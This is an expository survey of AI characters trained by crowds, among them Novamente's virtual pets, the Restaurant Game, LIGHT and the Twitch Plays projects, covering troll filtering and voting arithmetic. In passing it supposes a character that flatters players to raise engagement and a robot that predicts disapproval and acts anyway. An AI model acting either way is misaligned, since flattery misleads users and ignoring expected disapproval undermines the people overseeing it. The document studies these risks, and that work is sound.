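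In *Experiential Interactive Learning with Novamente*, Goertzel suggested that most of the system's first tasks should involve helping people or other agents achieve their goals, so that it would learn to cooperate from the start, rather than relying on fluency to produce good character. The result would depend heavily on who set the tasks. Developers can choose kind ones in a laboratory, but in Second Life the owners would choose, and a parrot that had learned to help its owner might help with a prank. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) thought it unlikely that any method could guarantee that an advanced AI would be friendly to humans.

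### What Novamente showed and released

In September 2007, Novamente announced its partnership with the Electric Sheep Company, a New York firm that helped it create the pets. The two companies planned to show their work at a virtual worlds conference in San Jose the following month. By March 2008, Novamente had a demonstration in which a man told a dog to sit, scolded it for lying down, and then sat down himself. The dog copied him, and he said "Good!" Kurzweil Library's *Virtual pets can learn just like babies* (2008) repeated the company's plan to release the software to users of worlds like Second Life later that year.

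Novamente also used imitative-reinforcement-corrective learning to teach agents simple acts of communication. *A pragmatic path toward endowing virtually-embodied AIs with human-level linguistic capability* (2008) describes how the company hoped to get from there to human-level conversation.

The language system Novamente later built depended much more on programmers than on owners. Goertzel, Pennachin and colleagues describe the PetBrain, software that controlled a dog in the virtual worlds Multiverse and RealXTend, in *A General Intelligence Oriented Architecture for Embodied Natural Language Processing*. The dog could use what it perceived to work out what people meant. If somebody mentioned a tree and a ball and then said "Grab it", the dog went for the ball because it could not pick up a tree. When asked what was next to the tree, it could answer that the red ball was. If it found an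 answer but could not put it into words, it replied, "I know the answer, but I don't know how to say it".

Much of this relied on hand-written rules for translating between English and the dog's internal records. Goertzel and colleagues called some of these rules a stopgap and thought that a more powerful system would have to learn them from experience. One component already drew on experience by finding remembered sentences similar in meaning to what the dog was meant to say and building new sentences from pieces of them. Talkative or abusive owners could have given such a dog new phrasings.

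It is doubtful that a crowd of users ever taught Novamente's pets. Goertzel's CV, which lists conferences as late as 2020, still describes the PetBrain as software "to be launched in an online children's game in April 2010", and no public report of that launch seems to exist. It also lists virtual dogs for the Electric Sheep Company among Novamente's contracts, without user numbers.

The research continued on a smaller scale. A Hong Kong grant paid for seven programmers to develop video game characters between 2010 and 2012. *Cognitive Synergy Between Procedural and Declarative Learning* (Goertzel et al., 2011) applied a related design to virtual agents and robots.

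Novamente does not appear to have published any data on mass teaching, such as how many owners taught its pets, how often their lessons conflicted, or whether pets with pooled knowledge learned faster than pets without it. Its demonstrations were evidence only that one patient teacher could train one dog. In 2008, Roy asked what results showed that Goertzel's team was making progress compared with others who had tried similar things.

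## The Restaurant Game and LIGHT: games that record players in order to train characters

Deb Roy was already collecting training data from a crowd when he asked Goertzel for results in 2008. In February 2007, he and Jeff Orkin, a former game programmer who was then at the MIT Media Lab, had released the Restaurant Game, which paired strangers online as a customer and a waitress. Roy and Orkin recorded everything the players did and said so that software could later play either part. In LIGHT, a text game that Facebook AI Research described in 2020, players talked directly to the characters they were training. Both games used imitation learning, with the players' words and actions as examples, and neither asked players to reward or punish a character.

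### Strangers in a restaurant

*The Restaurant Game* (Orkin and Roy, 2007) describes a deliberately simple set-up. The customer was told to have dinner, and the waitress was told to earn money. Players typed whatever they liked and clicked on objects to pick them up, sit on them or eat them. The average game lasted ten minutes and produced about 85 physical actions and 40 lines of dialogue. Orkin and Roy assumed that players already knew how people behave in restaurants and would act the same way in the game.

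Orkin and Roy hid even players' usernames from each other so that people would act their parts freely, without a reputation to protect. Unlike Cobot's regulars, a player who did something outrageous, such as stealing the cash register, would probably never hear about it from other players later.

By 25 June 2007, 3,355 people had completed 5,200 games. In December of that year, Orkin and Roy reported 7,504 players. Their *Automatic Learning and Generation of Social Behavior from Collective Human Gameplay* (2009) reported more than 11,000, and their *Capturing and Generating Social Behavior with The Restaurant Game* (2010) more than 15,000. The larger figures seem to include everyone who logged in. Orkin's doctoral thesis, *Collective Artificial Intelligence* (2013), gives the final totals. When the servers closed in September 2010, 15,965 people had logged in, but only 6,649 had completed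 a two-player game. The other 9,316 had found nobody to play with. The game's 10,027 recordings therefore came from about 42% of the people who had logged in.

### How a Plan Network works

A Plan Network is a statistical model of which actions and words usually follow one another in a particular role. To build one, a program first lists every action in the recordings and its circumstances, such as a seated customer picking up a salad with one bite missing. It then groups objects that people treat alike, such as salmon and steak, both of which customers eat and waitresses collect from the kitchen counter. After 5,000 games, grouping had reduced the list from 11,206 actions to 7,086.

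The program then counts how often each sequence of actions occurs. In an example from Orkin and Roy, customers sit down and then look at the menu in 3,000 games, and in 1,000 of those they eat next, so the probability of eating after those two actions is about 33%. The program does the same for sequences of words, and sets aside a little probability for sequences it has never seen. It combines these probabilities to estimate how likely a whole game is.

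The network also stores the conversations that took place between any two actions, including some that a scriptwriter would be unlikely to think of. For example, waitresses rarely touched the decorative fruit bowl in the kitchen, but when one picked it up, she put it on a table 63% of the time. The network has 37 examples of what people said when that happened, including a customer's compliment on the bananas.

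To find out whether the counts reflected normal restaurant behaviour, Orkin and Roy built a network from 4,800 games and had ten people rate how typical 300 other games were. The raters agreed closely. The network's estimates correlated with their ratings at 0.576, accounting for about a third of the variation. Using a likelihood cut-off of 0.04, the program accepted 75% of the games that people considered typical and rejected 73% of those they considered atypical. Orkin and Roy appear to have chosen the cut-off by looking at these same 300 games, so the program would probably do slightly worse on new ones.

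The program made many of its mistakes because it examined only a few steps at a time. In one game the two players filled the restaurant with pie and beer, which the program accepted because each order was normal by itself. It also had trouble detecting when a customer left without ordering, since the only odd thing about such a game is the missing order. And it could reject an ordinary dinner because the players had chatted about something unrelated to restaurants.

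### Pranks and rare behaviour

About a quarter of play was bizarre, according to Orkin. Some players stacked cherry cheesecakes into a staircase and climbed onto the roof. Hired annotators later read 1,000 recordings and marked 227 as junk, meaning they bore no resemblance to what people do in a restaurant.

The main protection against this was filtering out rare behaviour. To draw a picture of typical behaviour from about 5,000 games, Orkin and Roy dropped the least likely 35% of them and kept only steps that appeared in more than 6.5% of the rest. A prank therefore had to appear in more than 200 of the remaining games to be included. Few pranks were likely to be that common, because players could misbehave in far more ways than they could order dinner.

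Counting protects a system only while its pranksters are outnumbered or uncoordinated. Players from forums such as 4chan sometimes arrived in large numbers, so Orkin discarded the data from periods when most visitors to the download page came from a site like that. The rule also discarded serious players' games from those periods, and it couldn't help players who had been paired with troublemakers. Orkin worried that a bad first game would put them off for good.

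He and his colleagues tried a subtler method in Improviso, a later game about making a low-budget science fiction film. After each game, players said whether they would play with the same partner again, and the software avoided repeating pairings that either player had disliked. This was meant to gradually group troublemakers together without their noticing, whereas a ban might provoke them to attack the servers. Improviso recorded only 877 games, too few to show whether this worked.

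Filtering by frequency also removes material the developers wanted to keep. A witty reply may be as rare as a prank, so frequency alone can't distinguish them. In *Defense Abridged* (2013), a blog post about his thesis, Orkin says he spent a couple of years on automatic methods before concluding that they filtered out the nuance he had recorded thousands of people to capture.

### A waitress made from old recordings

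The first AI waitress replayed what a human waitress had done in one recorded game until the customer did something that didn't fit. It then switched to another recording that better matched recent events. To answer a remark, it searched recorded conversations that had followed the same physical action, found the customer line with the most similar wording and gave the reply a player had given to that line. Programs that Orkin and Roy call critics rejected steps that were impossible or very unlikely.

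An AI customer worked the same way, and the two could play together. The characters could repeat a player's joke word for word. When asked whether it had a reservation, the customer once replied, "I have personal reservations, but I waive them when it comes to lust", a line a player had originally written.

Orkin compared 100 games between two AI characters with 3,000 games between people, scoring each game by the share of its three-action sequences that also appeared in the human games. The AI games averaged 0.6, and a set of human games averaged 0.55. The test rewarded conventional short sequences, and the AI characters played more conventionally than people because the program's critics rejected anything unlikely. Even in the best-scoring AI game, at 0.85, the waitress brought a menu after the customer had already ordered, served lobster to somebody who had asked for salad, and ended by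 fetching one drink after another.

Orkin then hired seven people online, who spent 415 hours marking up 1,000 recordings at a cost of about $3,000. They grouped actions into events such as ordering or paying, and linked causes to effects. A link from "I'll have the steak" to the arrival of a steak let a critic reject a plan to serve pie. Orkin himself spent two weeks sorting 18,907 different lines into 3,568 groups of similar meaning.

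This meant that a behaviour no longer had to be common to influence the waitress, because the program could use an example that had occurred only once. Individual players could therefore have more influence than when behaviours were counted, but a paid annotator had first decided what their behaviour meant. Annotators also marked lines as polite, rude, flirtatious or drunk, so a designer could ask for a rude waitress and get one whose rude lines came from players.

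Twenty newcomers then had dinner with the AI waitress. Whenever they spoke, the program offered lines from earlier customers, and they either chose one that matched what they meant or gave up. When the program matched the recognised speech by words alone, they found a suitable line 60% of the time. When it also took into account what was happening in the meal, this rose to 88%. Much of the improvement came from cases where the speech recogniser failed completely. Matching by words was useless in these cases, but the context produced an acceptable line in 14 of 18. Each percentage comes from only 50 remarks by five people, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but context probably helped because the program had records of thousands of dinners showing what people say at moments such as the arrival of the bill.

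The AI waitress learned from recordings of people playing with each other. Its own behavior did not affect those recordings, so it could neither start a feedback loop nor benefit from one.

### LIGHT's training cycle

LIGHT is a text-based medieval fantasy world. As Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2020) explain in *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning*, a player receives a character, a backstory and a location, and talks to another character controlled by an AI model. Each character speaks six times. The player can then go somewhere else, wait for a new character to arrive, start again in a different role or stop. A separate scoring model, which the game presents as a dungeon master, awards stars for each line the player writes.

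The first models learned from about 111,000 lines of dialogue written by 1,052 paid crowdworkers. Shuster and colleagues put these models into the game and saved the resulting conversations. They divided the conversations into training examples, each containing the conversation so far and the next line, and kept only the examples in which a human had written the next line. They then trained new models on the old and new examples together and released those models into the game.

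Shuster and colleagues treated the human lines as correct because an engaged player will usually respond sensibly even when the model makes a mistake. Suppose a model playing a blacksmith mistakes the king for a baker and asks for a loaf. The player's indignant reply is still a good example of how a king might answer, but a new model trained on the blacksmith's line would learn to repeat the mistake. When the researchers trained on the models' lines instead, accuracy on players' conversations fell from 86.05% to 73.96%.

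The researchers also tried dropping conversations in which the player had earned few stars, but this made the models worse. Accuracy fell from 87.06% to 86.69% without the conversations that scored below 6 stars, which players had abandoned partway through, and to 85.38% without those below 9. When the researchers compared equal numbers of examples, models trained on the high-scoring ones did better. However, the conversations used for testing had all scored at least 9 stars, which gave high-scoring examples an advantage. On crowdworkers' conversations, which did not have this bias, the benefit of high scores was smaller.

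### What three rounds of training achieved

When Shuster and colleagues froze the collection, 13,188 people had played. Their games produced 41,131 conversations for training, containing 230,992 human lines. The table shows how often a model picked out of 20 candidates the line a person had written. Random guessing would succeed 5% of the time.

| | Examples from players | Accuracy on players' conversations | Accuracy on crowdworkers' conversations, familiar locations | Accuracy on crowdworkers' conversations, new locations |
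|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0 | 81.61% | 87.12% | 82.43% |
| Round 2 | 50,982 | 84.60% | 87.65% | 82.70% |
| Round 3 | 230,992 (180,010 of them new) | 87.63% | 87.72% | 83.48% |

The improvement on players' conversations was about six percentage points, compared with one or less on crowdworkers'. Much of what the models learned was therefore how these players talk. Players used "stab" 8.5 times as often as crowdworkers, "smiles" 12.9 times as often and "ur" 93 times as often, and they mentioned peasants and fields about half as often. The players' test conversations came from the Round 2 deployment, as did most of the players' examples used to train the Round 3 models, which may explain part of the last increase.

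A model trained on players' examples scored 83.59% on players' conversations, compared with 80.63% for one trained on the same number of crowdworker examples. Using all the players' examples raised the score to 85.95%, and combining the two sources raised it to 87.2%, with no sign that the improvement was levelling off.

Each line from a player cost a fifth as much as a line from a crowdworker. Players' lines were also more useful, so reaching 80.63% with crowdworkers alone cost more than eight times as much. The money spent on all the players' examples would have bought enough crowdworker lines to reach only about 77.5%. These comparisons include the cost of advertising the game but not the work of building it. They also measure success on players' conversations, so they show how useful volunteers' lines are for training a model to talk to those volunteers.

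### Stars for likely-sounding lines

The scoring model in LIGHT compares a player's line with lines from its training data and ranks them by how likely each would be at that point in the conversation. The player's line earns four stars if it ranks in the top 100, three in the top 1,000, two in the top 2,000 and one star otherwise. Players' star totals appear on a leaderboard, and a player who collects enough stars in one conversation wins a badge.

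The scoring model may have influenced how players wrote the dialogue used to train the models. Anyone who wants to climb the leaderboard has a reason to write lines that the scoring model rates as likely. Suppose somebody playing a castle guard types "Halt! Who goes there?" and gets four stars, then tries an odd joke about the moat and gets one. They will probably joke less the next time they play a guard. The next dialogue model is then trained on more conventional dialogue, and if the developers retrain the scoring model on the same dialogue, original lines may score even lower.

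This is an inference, because Shuster and colleagues introduced the stars to motivate players and did not test whether they changed how people wrote. The players' lines with slang and daggers suggest that the effect was limited, since such lines were rare in the crowdworkers' dialogue. Hiding the stars from a random half of the players and comparing what the two groups wrote would have measured the effect.

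### What players couldn't teach

The characters in LIGHT chose each reply from a list of existing lines, all of which the developers had checked for offensive language. The researchers also trained models that could write new sentences, but kept them out of the game for safety reasons.

An abusive player could therefore affect when a character used the lines on its list, but could not add an insult to the list. Cobot was similarly limited to nine actions, although LIGHT's list was far longer. A player who thought of a good line for a dragon also couldn't teach a character to say it unless the developers checked it and added it to the list. BlenderBot 3, which the same company later released to the public, wrote its own replies and had no such limit.

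A list of inoffensive lines doesn't guarantee inoffensive conversations, because a harmless line like "Yes, with pleasure" can be a reply to someone who asks a character to burn down the village. The fantasy setting makes this less of a problem, as Shuster and colleagues point out, because a thief who threatens to steal your money is only playing a part, while the same threat from a digital assistant would be alarming.

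### What the continue rate measures

To find out whether players liked the new models, Shuster and colleagues measured the continue rate, the share of conversations after which the player starts another. The game picked a model at random for each conversation, so differences between models running at the same time were unlikely to come from differences between players.

| Change | Effect on the continue rate, in percentage points |
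|---|---|
| Adding the players' examples from Round 1 | +1.3 ± 0.7 |
| Training the model not to repeat earlier lines | +2.6 ± 1.3 |
| Adjusting how specific its replies are | +2.5 ± 1.1 |
| Using a model with 622 million parameters instead of 90 million | −3.2 ± 0.7 |
| Offering three ways to continue instead of one | +3.3 ± 1.6 |

The rates ranged from 68% to 75% and all come from Round 2. Shuster and colleagues did not compare them across rounds because they had changed the game between rounds. Only Round 2 therefore supports the claim that players enjoyed the retrained models more, whereas three rounds support the claim that accuracy improved. Retraining had a smaller effect on enjoyment than redesigning the menu, but the menu result is less reliable because it comes from a before-and-after comparison.

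Even a small increase in the chance that a player continues after a conversation brings in more data. If that chance were the same after every conversation, raising it from 74% to 75.3% would lengthen the average visit from about 3.8 conversations to 4, producing roughly 5% more training examples for the same advertising.

The larger model lost more players even though it contradicted itself less, stayed on topic more and was less likely to get its character or location wrong. Crowdworkers gave the two models nearly identical overall scores, 3.69 for the larger and 3.67 for the smaller, but they marked the larger one's lines as repetitive or boring more than twice as often. Unpaid players can leave when they are bored, so the continue rate reflected boredom that accuracy did not measure.

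It can also rise for reasons largely unrelated to how well a character performs. PUBG: Battlegrounds is a shooting game in which dozens of players try to outlast one another. In 2020 its developers added AI opponents to some matches. Zhechao Yang, Qili Wang and Liangfei Qiu followed 3,798 players from December 2019 to August 2020. According to George Mason University's *Fake it until they make it* (2026), those who met AI opponents spent 49.3% more time playing each week and played 16.7% more games than those who did not.

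The AI opponents were deliberately bad at the game. *Online Appendices for "Interlopers or Catalysts?"* reports that they eliminated opponents from an average of 2.7 metres away, and that 92.5% of the human players had done so from further away. Players knew that some opponents were artificial, but the University of Florida's *Video game AI opponents boost play time, gaming with friends* (2026) notes that they could not tell which. The study itself, *Interlopers or Catalysts?*, suggests that people took easy wins as evidence of their own skill and became keener to play.

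Players were not randomly assigned, so the comparison group, who stuck to matches without AI, may have differed from the other players in ways the researchers could not fully adjust for. The researchers did test one alternative explanation, that AI opponents helped matches start sooner, and found no significant change in waiting times.

If the explanation is right, play time rose by about half because the opponents were easy to beat and hard to recognise. The extra time may still have been good for the players. Yang argues that novices stayed long enough to improve, which eventually gave the experts better opponents. But one could not tell any of this from play time alone. A LIGHT character that praised everything the player said, or a scoring model that gave stars too easily, might similarly raise the continue rate without improving the conversation.

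Shuster and colleagues used the continue rate to compare models, not to train them, so the models could not directly learn to raise it. A developer who keeps picking the model with the highest rate will still end up favouring whatever keeps people playing, though more slowly than one who trains directly on engagement.

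## Twitch audiences that vote on what an agent does

Viewers who share one character on a live stream have to agree on what it does, unlike players of LIGHT, who each talked to a character alone. Two projects tried this on Twitch, where people broadcast video games and viewers comment in a chat window. In Twitch Plays Pokémon (2014), the audience controlled a game character directly. The character learned nothing, so the project isolates the problem of combining many people's commands. In Twitch Plays Robotics, which ran three times between 2015 and 2020, viewers made up commands for simulated robots and voted on whether the robots obeyed.

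### One character and a million players

Pokémon Red is a role-playing game in which the player walks around a map, catches creatures and trains them to fight. It needs only seven buttons. On 12 February 2014, an anonymous developer set up a program that sent the game every button name typed in the Twitch chat. According to Twitch's *TPP Victory! The Thundershock Heard Around the World* (2014), 1,165,140 people sent more than 122 million commands and finished the game after 16 days and nearly 8 hours. *The dynamics of collective social behavior in a crowd controlled game* (Aleta and Moreno, 2019) reports that a single player needs 26 hours on average, so the crowd took about 15 times as long.

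Twitch Plays Pokémon carried out one command at a time and ignored any that arrived in the meantime. By Twitch's count, about 87 commands arrived every second, so the game ignored most of them. Haque (2019), in *Twitch Plays Pokemon, Machine Learns Twitch*, notes that this amounts to picking a command at random, with popular commands more likely to be chosen. If 95% of players press right and 5% press down, the character goes down about once in 20 steps.

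The character can usually undo a wrong step by walking back. On the third day, however, it reached a path above a row of ledges, which characters can jump down but not climb. One press of "down" at the wrong moment sent it back to the start of the path, and the crowd spent 15 hours in an area that one player can cross in less than two minutes. If such a path is ten steps long and 95% of the commands are right, the character has a 60% chance of getting across (0.95^10). If 80% are right, the chance is 11%.

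The players also saw the game 20 to 30 seconds late. Aleta and Moreno simulated the ledge with 100 players and a delay of 25 seconds. If all 100 sent the best command for the position on their screens, the character went round in a loop forever, because everyone was reacting to a place it had already left. When one player in 100 pressed buttons at random, the crossing took almost 3,000 hours on average. The crossing was quickest when about 40% of players pressed at random. When there was little randomness, even trolls who only pressed "down" could help, because they broke the loop.

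Random button presses helped in this model only because the sensible players all made the same mistake at the same time. A shorter delay would have prevented that mistake.

Chen (2014), in *A Crude Analysis of Twitch Plays Pokemon*, used a simpler model in which a second copy of a correct command undoes the first. With a delay of 0.15 seconds and players who were each right 99% of the time, going from one player to 19 cut the expected playing time about sevenfold, because somebody always reacted quickly. Beyond 19 players, duplicate commands began to undo progress, and with more than 46 the crowd was no longer sure to finish. With a delay of 20 seconds, the same formula gives a limit of one player. Since more than a million people did finish the game, the model must exaggerate the harm of duplicates. Pressing "right" twice in a long corridor, for example, does no damage.

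### Anarchy and democracy

On the sixth day, after the crowd had been stuck on a puzzle for almost 24 hours, the developer changed the program so that it counted commands for several seconds and carried out the most popular one. Players protested by typing "start9", which opened and closed the menu repeatedly so that the character couldn't move. Within three minutes, these commands rose from 4 a minute to more than 300, and the developer undid the change.

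Two hours later, the developer let players choose between the rules by typing "anarchy" or "democracy". Anarchy was the original free-for-all, and democracy was the count, now held every five seconds. Democracy began when its share of these votes passed 75% and ended when the share fell below 25%. The developer later changed these thresholds to 80% and 50%.

Of the nearly 400,000 people who voted on the mode, 54% only ever chose democracy, 28% only ever chose anarchy and 18% chose each at least once. Yet the crowd played most of the game under anarchy, largely because democracy needed 75% of the votes to win. Even if everyone who ever voted for democracy had done so at the same moment, it would have received only 72%, so it could win only when some of its opponents were not voting.

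Supporters of democracy also tended to lose control soon after winning it. Aleta and Moreno found that they stopped voting on the mode and went back to playing, while the anarchists kept voting. The democracy supporters did better in the safari zone, a part of the game with a limited number of steps, where they learned to keep voting for democracy instead of playing.

Players repeated the start9 protest whenever democracy mode returned. Ten days after the first protest, fewer than 10% of the protesters had taken part in that one, so newcomers had apparently learned the habit from existing players.

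### Looking for trolls

Haque tried to identify trolls from 38 million chat messages collected over 73 days. Haque's program described each user by ten figures, such as how often they pressed the most popular button and how often they pressed START. START opens the menu, which usually delays everyone, but players need it to cut down a bush that blocks their way. The program therefore compared each user's commands with what others typed in the same 20 seconds.

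The program classed users as trolls if their figures were far enough from the average, and Haque's cut-off picked out about 1% of them. Nobody knew who the real trolls were, so Haque could only check the program on a few test accounts he had used to play well or badly, which it classified correctly. Aleta and Moreno looked for trolls at the ledge, where "down" was rarely useful. Among the most active players there, 1% pressed "down" more than half the time, and 7% pressed it unusually often.

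The estimates are similar, but both methods flag people as trolls for behaving differently from the crowd. Some players knew about the delay and deliberately pressed other buttons to compensate, so they could easily be mistaken for trolls. A large group of real trolls would be harder to spot, because hundreds of people pressing START together may seem to be trying to get past a bush.

### When a majority gets it right

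Suppose nine people vote on whether a robot has obeyed a command. Each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The chance of exactly k correct votes is the number of ways to choose k people from nine, multiplied by 0.7^k × 0.3^(9−k). Adding this up for k from 5 to 9 gives about a 90% chance that the majority is right.

Now suppose that three of the nine voters are trolls who always vote wrongly. A correct majority then needs at least five of the six honest voters to vote correctly. The chance of exactly five doing so is 6 × 0.7^5 × 0.3, or 30%, and the chance of all six is 0.7^6, or 12%, so the majority is correct 42% of the time. The table compares majority voting with three other rules.

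| Rule | Nine honest voters | Six honest voters and three trolls |
|---|---|---|
| Follow one voter picked at random, as in anarchy | 70% | 47% |
| Follow the majority | 90% | 42% |
| Identify the trolls and ignore them (a coin settles ties) | 90% | 84% |
| Identify the trolls and reverse their votes | 90% | 99% |

With this many trolls, majority voting does worse than picking a voter at random. Adding voters would not help if a third of them were still trolls. In a crowd of 900, the 600 honest voters would cast about 420 correct votes, 30 fewer than half the crowd, and the majority would almost always be wrong. Voters who are right 70% of the time can reliably outvote trolls only if trolls make up less than about 29% of the crowd. Estimates for Twitch Plays Pokémon are well below that threshold.

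This arithmetic goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who proved the first jury theorem in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, he assumed a choice between two options, competent voters and independent judgements. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence assumption "notoriously violated". They prove a weaker theorem, in which large crowds still do better than small groups but are not infallible. At the ledge, the players' judgements were not independent because everyone saw the same outdated picture, so extra players could not correct the shared error.

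### Voting on robots

Viewers of Twitch Plays Robotics voted to judge what a robot had just done, rather than to steer it step by step. *Robots can ground crowd-proposed symbols by forming theories of group mind* (Anetsberger and Bongard, 2016) describes the first version, which ran for 22 days in 2015. Every three minutes, the program issued the command viewers had typed most often. It showed one robot at a time for 30 seconds, and viewers typed "y" if the robot was obeying and "n" if it wasn't. *Morphology dictates a robot's ability to ground crowd-proposed language* (Mahoor, Felag and Bongard, 2017) describes the 2017 version, in which viewers could also type "l" for like or "d" for dislike, so they could report that they enjoyed a robot's performance even when it disobeyed.

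The video reached viewers 10 to 20 seconds late. With a 15-second delay, viewers spend the first half of each trial watching the previous robot, so a program that assigns every vote to the current robot will assign about half of them to the wrong one.

Misplaced votes can erase the benefit of having nine voters. If the previous robot deserved the same verdict as the current one, the misplaced votes do no harm, and the majority is still right 90% of the time. If it deserved the opposite verdict, the misplaced votes cancel the others, and the majority is right only half the time. If both cases are equally common, the majority is right 70% of the time on average, the same as one voter whose vote reaches the right robot.

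To keep late votes from going to the wrong robot, Anetsberger and Bongard coloured successive robots blue, orange and violet. Viewers put the first letter of the colour before their vote, so "bn" meant that the blue robot was not obeying. Mahoor and colleagues used six colours but still warned that a late vote could go to the wrong robot. *Crowd grounding* (Matthews and Bongard, 2020) describes the third version, in which each of ten robots had its own colour and could not return until three other trials had passed.

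To encourage people to take part, the 2017 version gave them one point for every vote or command, whether careful or careless, and displayed the names of the five highest scorers.

### Which robots were easiest to judge

The votes in the 2017 version also determined which robots the program kept. It compared pairs of robots by obedience (yes votes minus no votes) and popularity (likes minus dislikes), and replaced the loser with a slightly altered copy of the winner. Over 31 days, 550 users typed 516 different commands, cast 12,247 yes or no votes, and gave 4,982 likes or dislikes.

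The robots did not learn to obey more commands over time. A robot that had become good at one command could fail at the next and disappear. Each robot also received the command as a single random number, so "hop" might be no closer to "jump" than to "stop".

Mahoor and colleagues then tested whether a program could learn to predict the votes from a robot's movements, and whether this was easier for some body shapes than others. They wanted robots to be able to predict how people would judge an action before taking it, although they recognised that a robot might predict disapproval and act anyway.

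The robots had ten body shapes, including a snake, a ball with a pendulum inside, and several with legs. The researchers used only votes on "move" and "stop", and counted a "no" under "stop" as a "yes" under "move". They excluded two shapes that had too few approved trials, and took 200 trials for each of the other eight, half approved and half disapproved. For each shape, they trained a neural network on the position of the robot's head and the average movement of its joints, and compared the network's errors with those it made when they shuffled the votes.

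The network did better on the real votes for seven of the eight shapes, all except the quadruped. It predicted votes most accurately for the tablebot, whose four legs move only forwards and backwards, and the starfishbot, which has four jointed legs. The quadruped has the same number of legs and joints as the starfishbot, so the number of parts cannot explain the difference between them.

Viewers may have found it easier to see whether robots of some shapes were obeying, and so agreed more about them, but Mahoor and colleagues did not test this. The errors were fairly large, even though it should be easy to tell a moving robot from a stationary one. The result, which covers only one pair of commands, suggests that a robot's body affects how clearly a crowd can teach it.

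### Most robots had a jury of one

The third version of Twitch Plays Robotics ran from May 2019 to March 2020. Viewers saw two robots side by side and voted for the one that better obeyed the command. Of more than two million trials, only 28,409 (1.2%) received any votes. Matthews and Bongard report that 827 people voted an average of 38 times each. That comes to about 31,000 votes, or about 1.1 per trial that received any. In 2015, the figure was about 1.2. Most verdicts came from one person, so a majority could rarely correct that person's mistakes.

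Half the voters cast six or fewer votes, while one person cast 3,963, about an eighth of the total. Robots from longer-surviving lines received only slightly more approval than new ones (a rank correlation of 0.13). The votes seem to have improved the robots a little, but they were spread over 641 commands, most of which were unlikely to get enough votes to teach the robots anything.

### Estimating who is reliable

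An agent's developers can give better judges more weight, even without knowing any of the right answers, by looking at how often the judges agree. Suppose three voters answer the same series of two-option questions and make independent mistakes. Ana and Ben agree on 74% of the questions, Ana and Cleo on 58%, and Ben and Cleo on 56%. If p is the share of questions that a voter gets right, then for any two voters:

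2 × agreement − 1 = (2p₁ − 1) × (2p₂ − 1)

The left-hand side is 0.48 for Ana and Ben, 0.16 for Ana and Cleo, and 0.12 for Ben and Cleo. Multiplying the first two figures and dividing by the third gives 0.64, which is the square of 2p − 1 for Ana. So 2p − 1 is 0.8, and Ana is right 90% of the time. The same method gives 80% for Ben and 60% for Cleo.

However, 0.64 is also the square of −0.8. If Ana were right 10% of the time, Ben 20% and Cleo 40%, they would agree exactly as often as before. Agreement alone cannot distinguish good judges from people who are usually wrong, so the method has to assume that most of the crowd is honest.

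*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) applies this idea to reinforcement learning. Its program calculates a weight for each user from the pattern of agreement among all the users, using the leading eigenvector of their covariance matrix, and then takes a weighted vote. It was tested on 300 simulated crowds of 7, 11 or 15 users, most of whom were wrong 15% to 40% of the time. The program made fewer errors than a plain majority vote in about 90% of the crowds, usually by up to four percentage points. The advantage was greatest when some users were much better than others.

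They then trained simulated robots to walk or run, using feedback from a crowd for which the method was about four points more accurate than majority vote. These robots did better than those trained by majority vote in all three tasks. With another crowd, for which the two methods were about equally accurate, there was little difference.

All the feedback came from programs that made independent mistakes. Real voters who copy one another agree more often, so the method can mistake them for reliable judges. Chhan and colleagues cite a proof that it can withstand a small group of users who work together, but one person with enough fake accounts could create a larger group. The method also requires every user to answer every question, but very few pairs of users in Twitch Plays Robotics can have judged enough of the same trials to be compared.

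### Choosing what to ask

An agent can also make better use of scarce votes by asking only about actions for which an answer would teach it something. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) had an agent ask for feedback on the actions it was least sure about. The agent also estimated each trainer's reliability, and it received the feedback in addition to a reward from its task.

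In most of the tests, the four simulated trainers were right 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time. If the program knew these figures, approval from the first trainer would multiply the odds that an action was best by 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9. Disapproval from the second would divide the odds by 4, and disapproval from the third by 1.5. Because the fourth trainer is usually mistaken, its disapproval would multiply the odds by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3. If the first trainer approved and the other three disapproved, the odds would still rise by a factor of 3.5.

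The method did best in a simulation of type 1 diabetes, in which the agent chose insulin doses for virtual patients. The table shows how much of the time their blood glucose stayed within the target range during training.

| Virtual patient | No feedback | Feedback on random actions | Feedback on uncertain actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 36.7% | 49.5% | 54.4% |
| Adolescent | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75.6% |
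| Adult | 60.6% | 80.4% | 88.6% |

Most of the improvement came from having feedback at all, and choosing which questions to ask added another five to eight points. That choice made almost no difference in a taxi game with many good routes, but it mattered more in mazes where the agent had to pass through particular gaps.

Erskine and colleagues also set their program to trust new trainers, treating each one as though they had already given 100 judgements, 90 of them right. A troll who always answered wrongly would have to give more than 80 answers before the program rated them as wrong more often than right. After six answers, the number a typical voter gave in the third robot experiment, the program would still estimate the troll's accuracy at about 85%. A more sceptical starting point would catch trolls sooner but would also give honest newcomers less influence.

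### A mistaken minority or a different preference

Reliability estimates count disagreement with the crowd as error, but people may disagree because they have different goals. Aleta and Moreno suggest that some players preferred anarchy because the game responded continuously, even if not to their own commands. Those players may have known that democracy would solve a puzzle sooner.

Chhan and colleagues simulated a divided crowd with a hopping robot and 15 users, 11 of whom wanted it to move forward quickly while 4 wanted it to jump high. Early in training, the program gave most of the first group positive weights and most of the second group negative ones. A weighted vote would then count a negatively weighted user's approval of jumping as a reason not to jump, just as it would reverse a troll's vote. Later, the robot learned to do both at once, so the two groups gave the same answers and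 the program could no longer tell them apart.

In a crowd of 150 with a similar split, the program sorted users into two groups and worked out each group's preferences separately, with errors of about 1% for the minority and none for the majority. Developers could use this to train a separate policy for each group, much as Cobot learned one for each user. They would first have to decide whether the minority had a legitimate wish or was trying to ruin the robot, which they can't determine from the votes.

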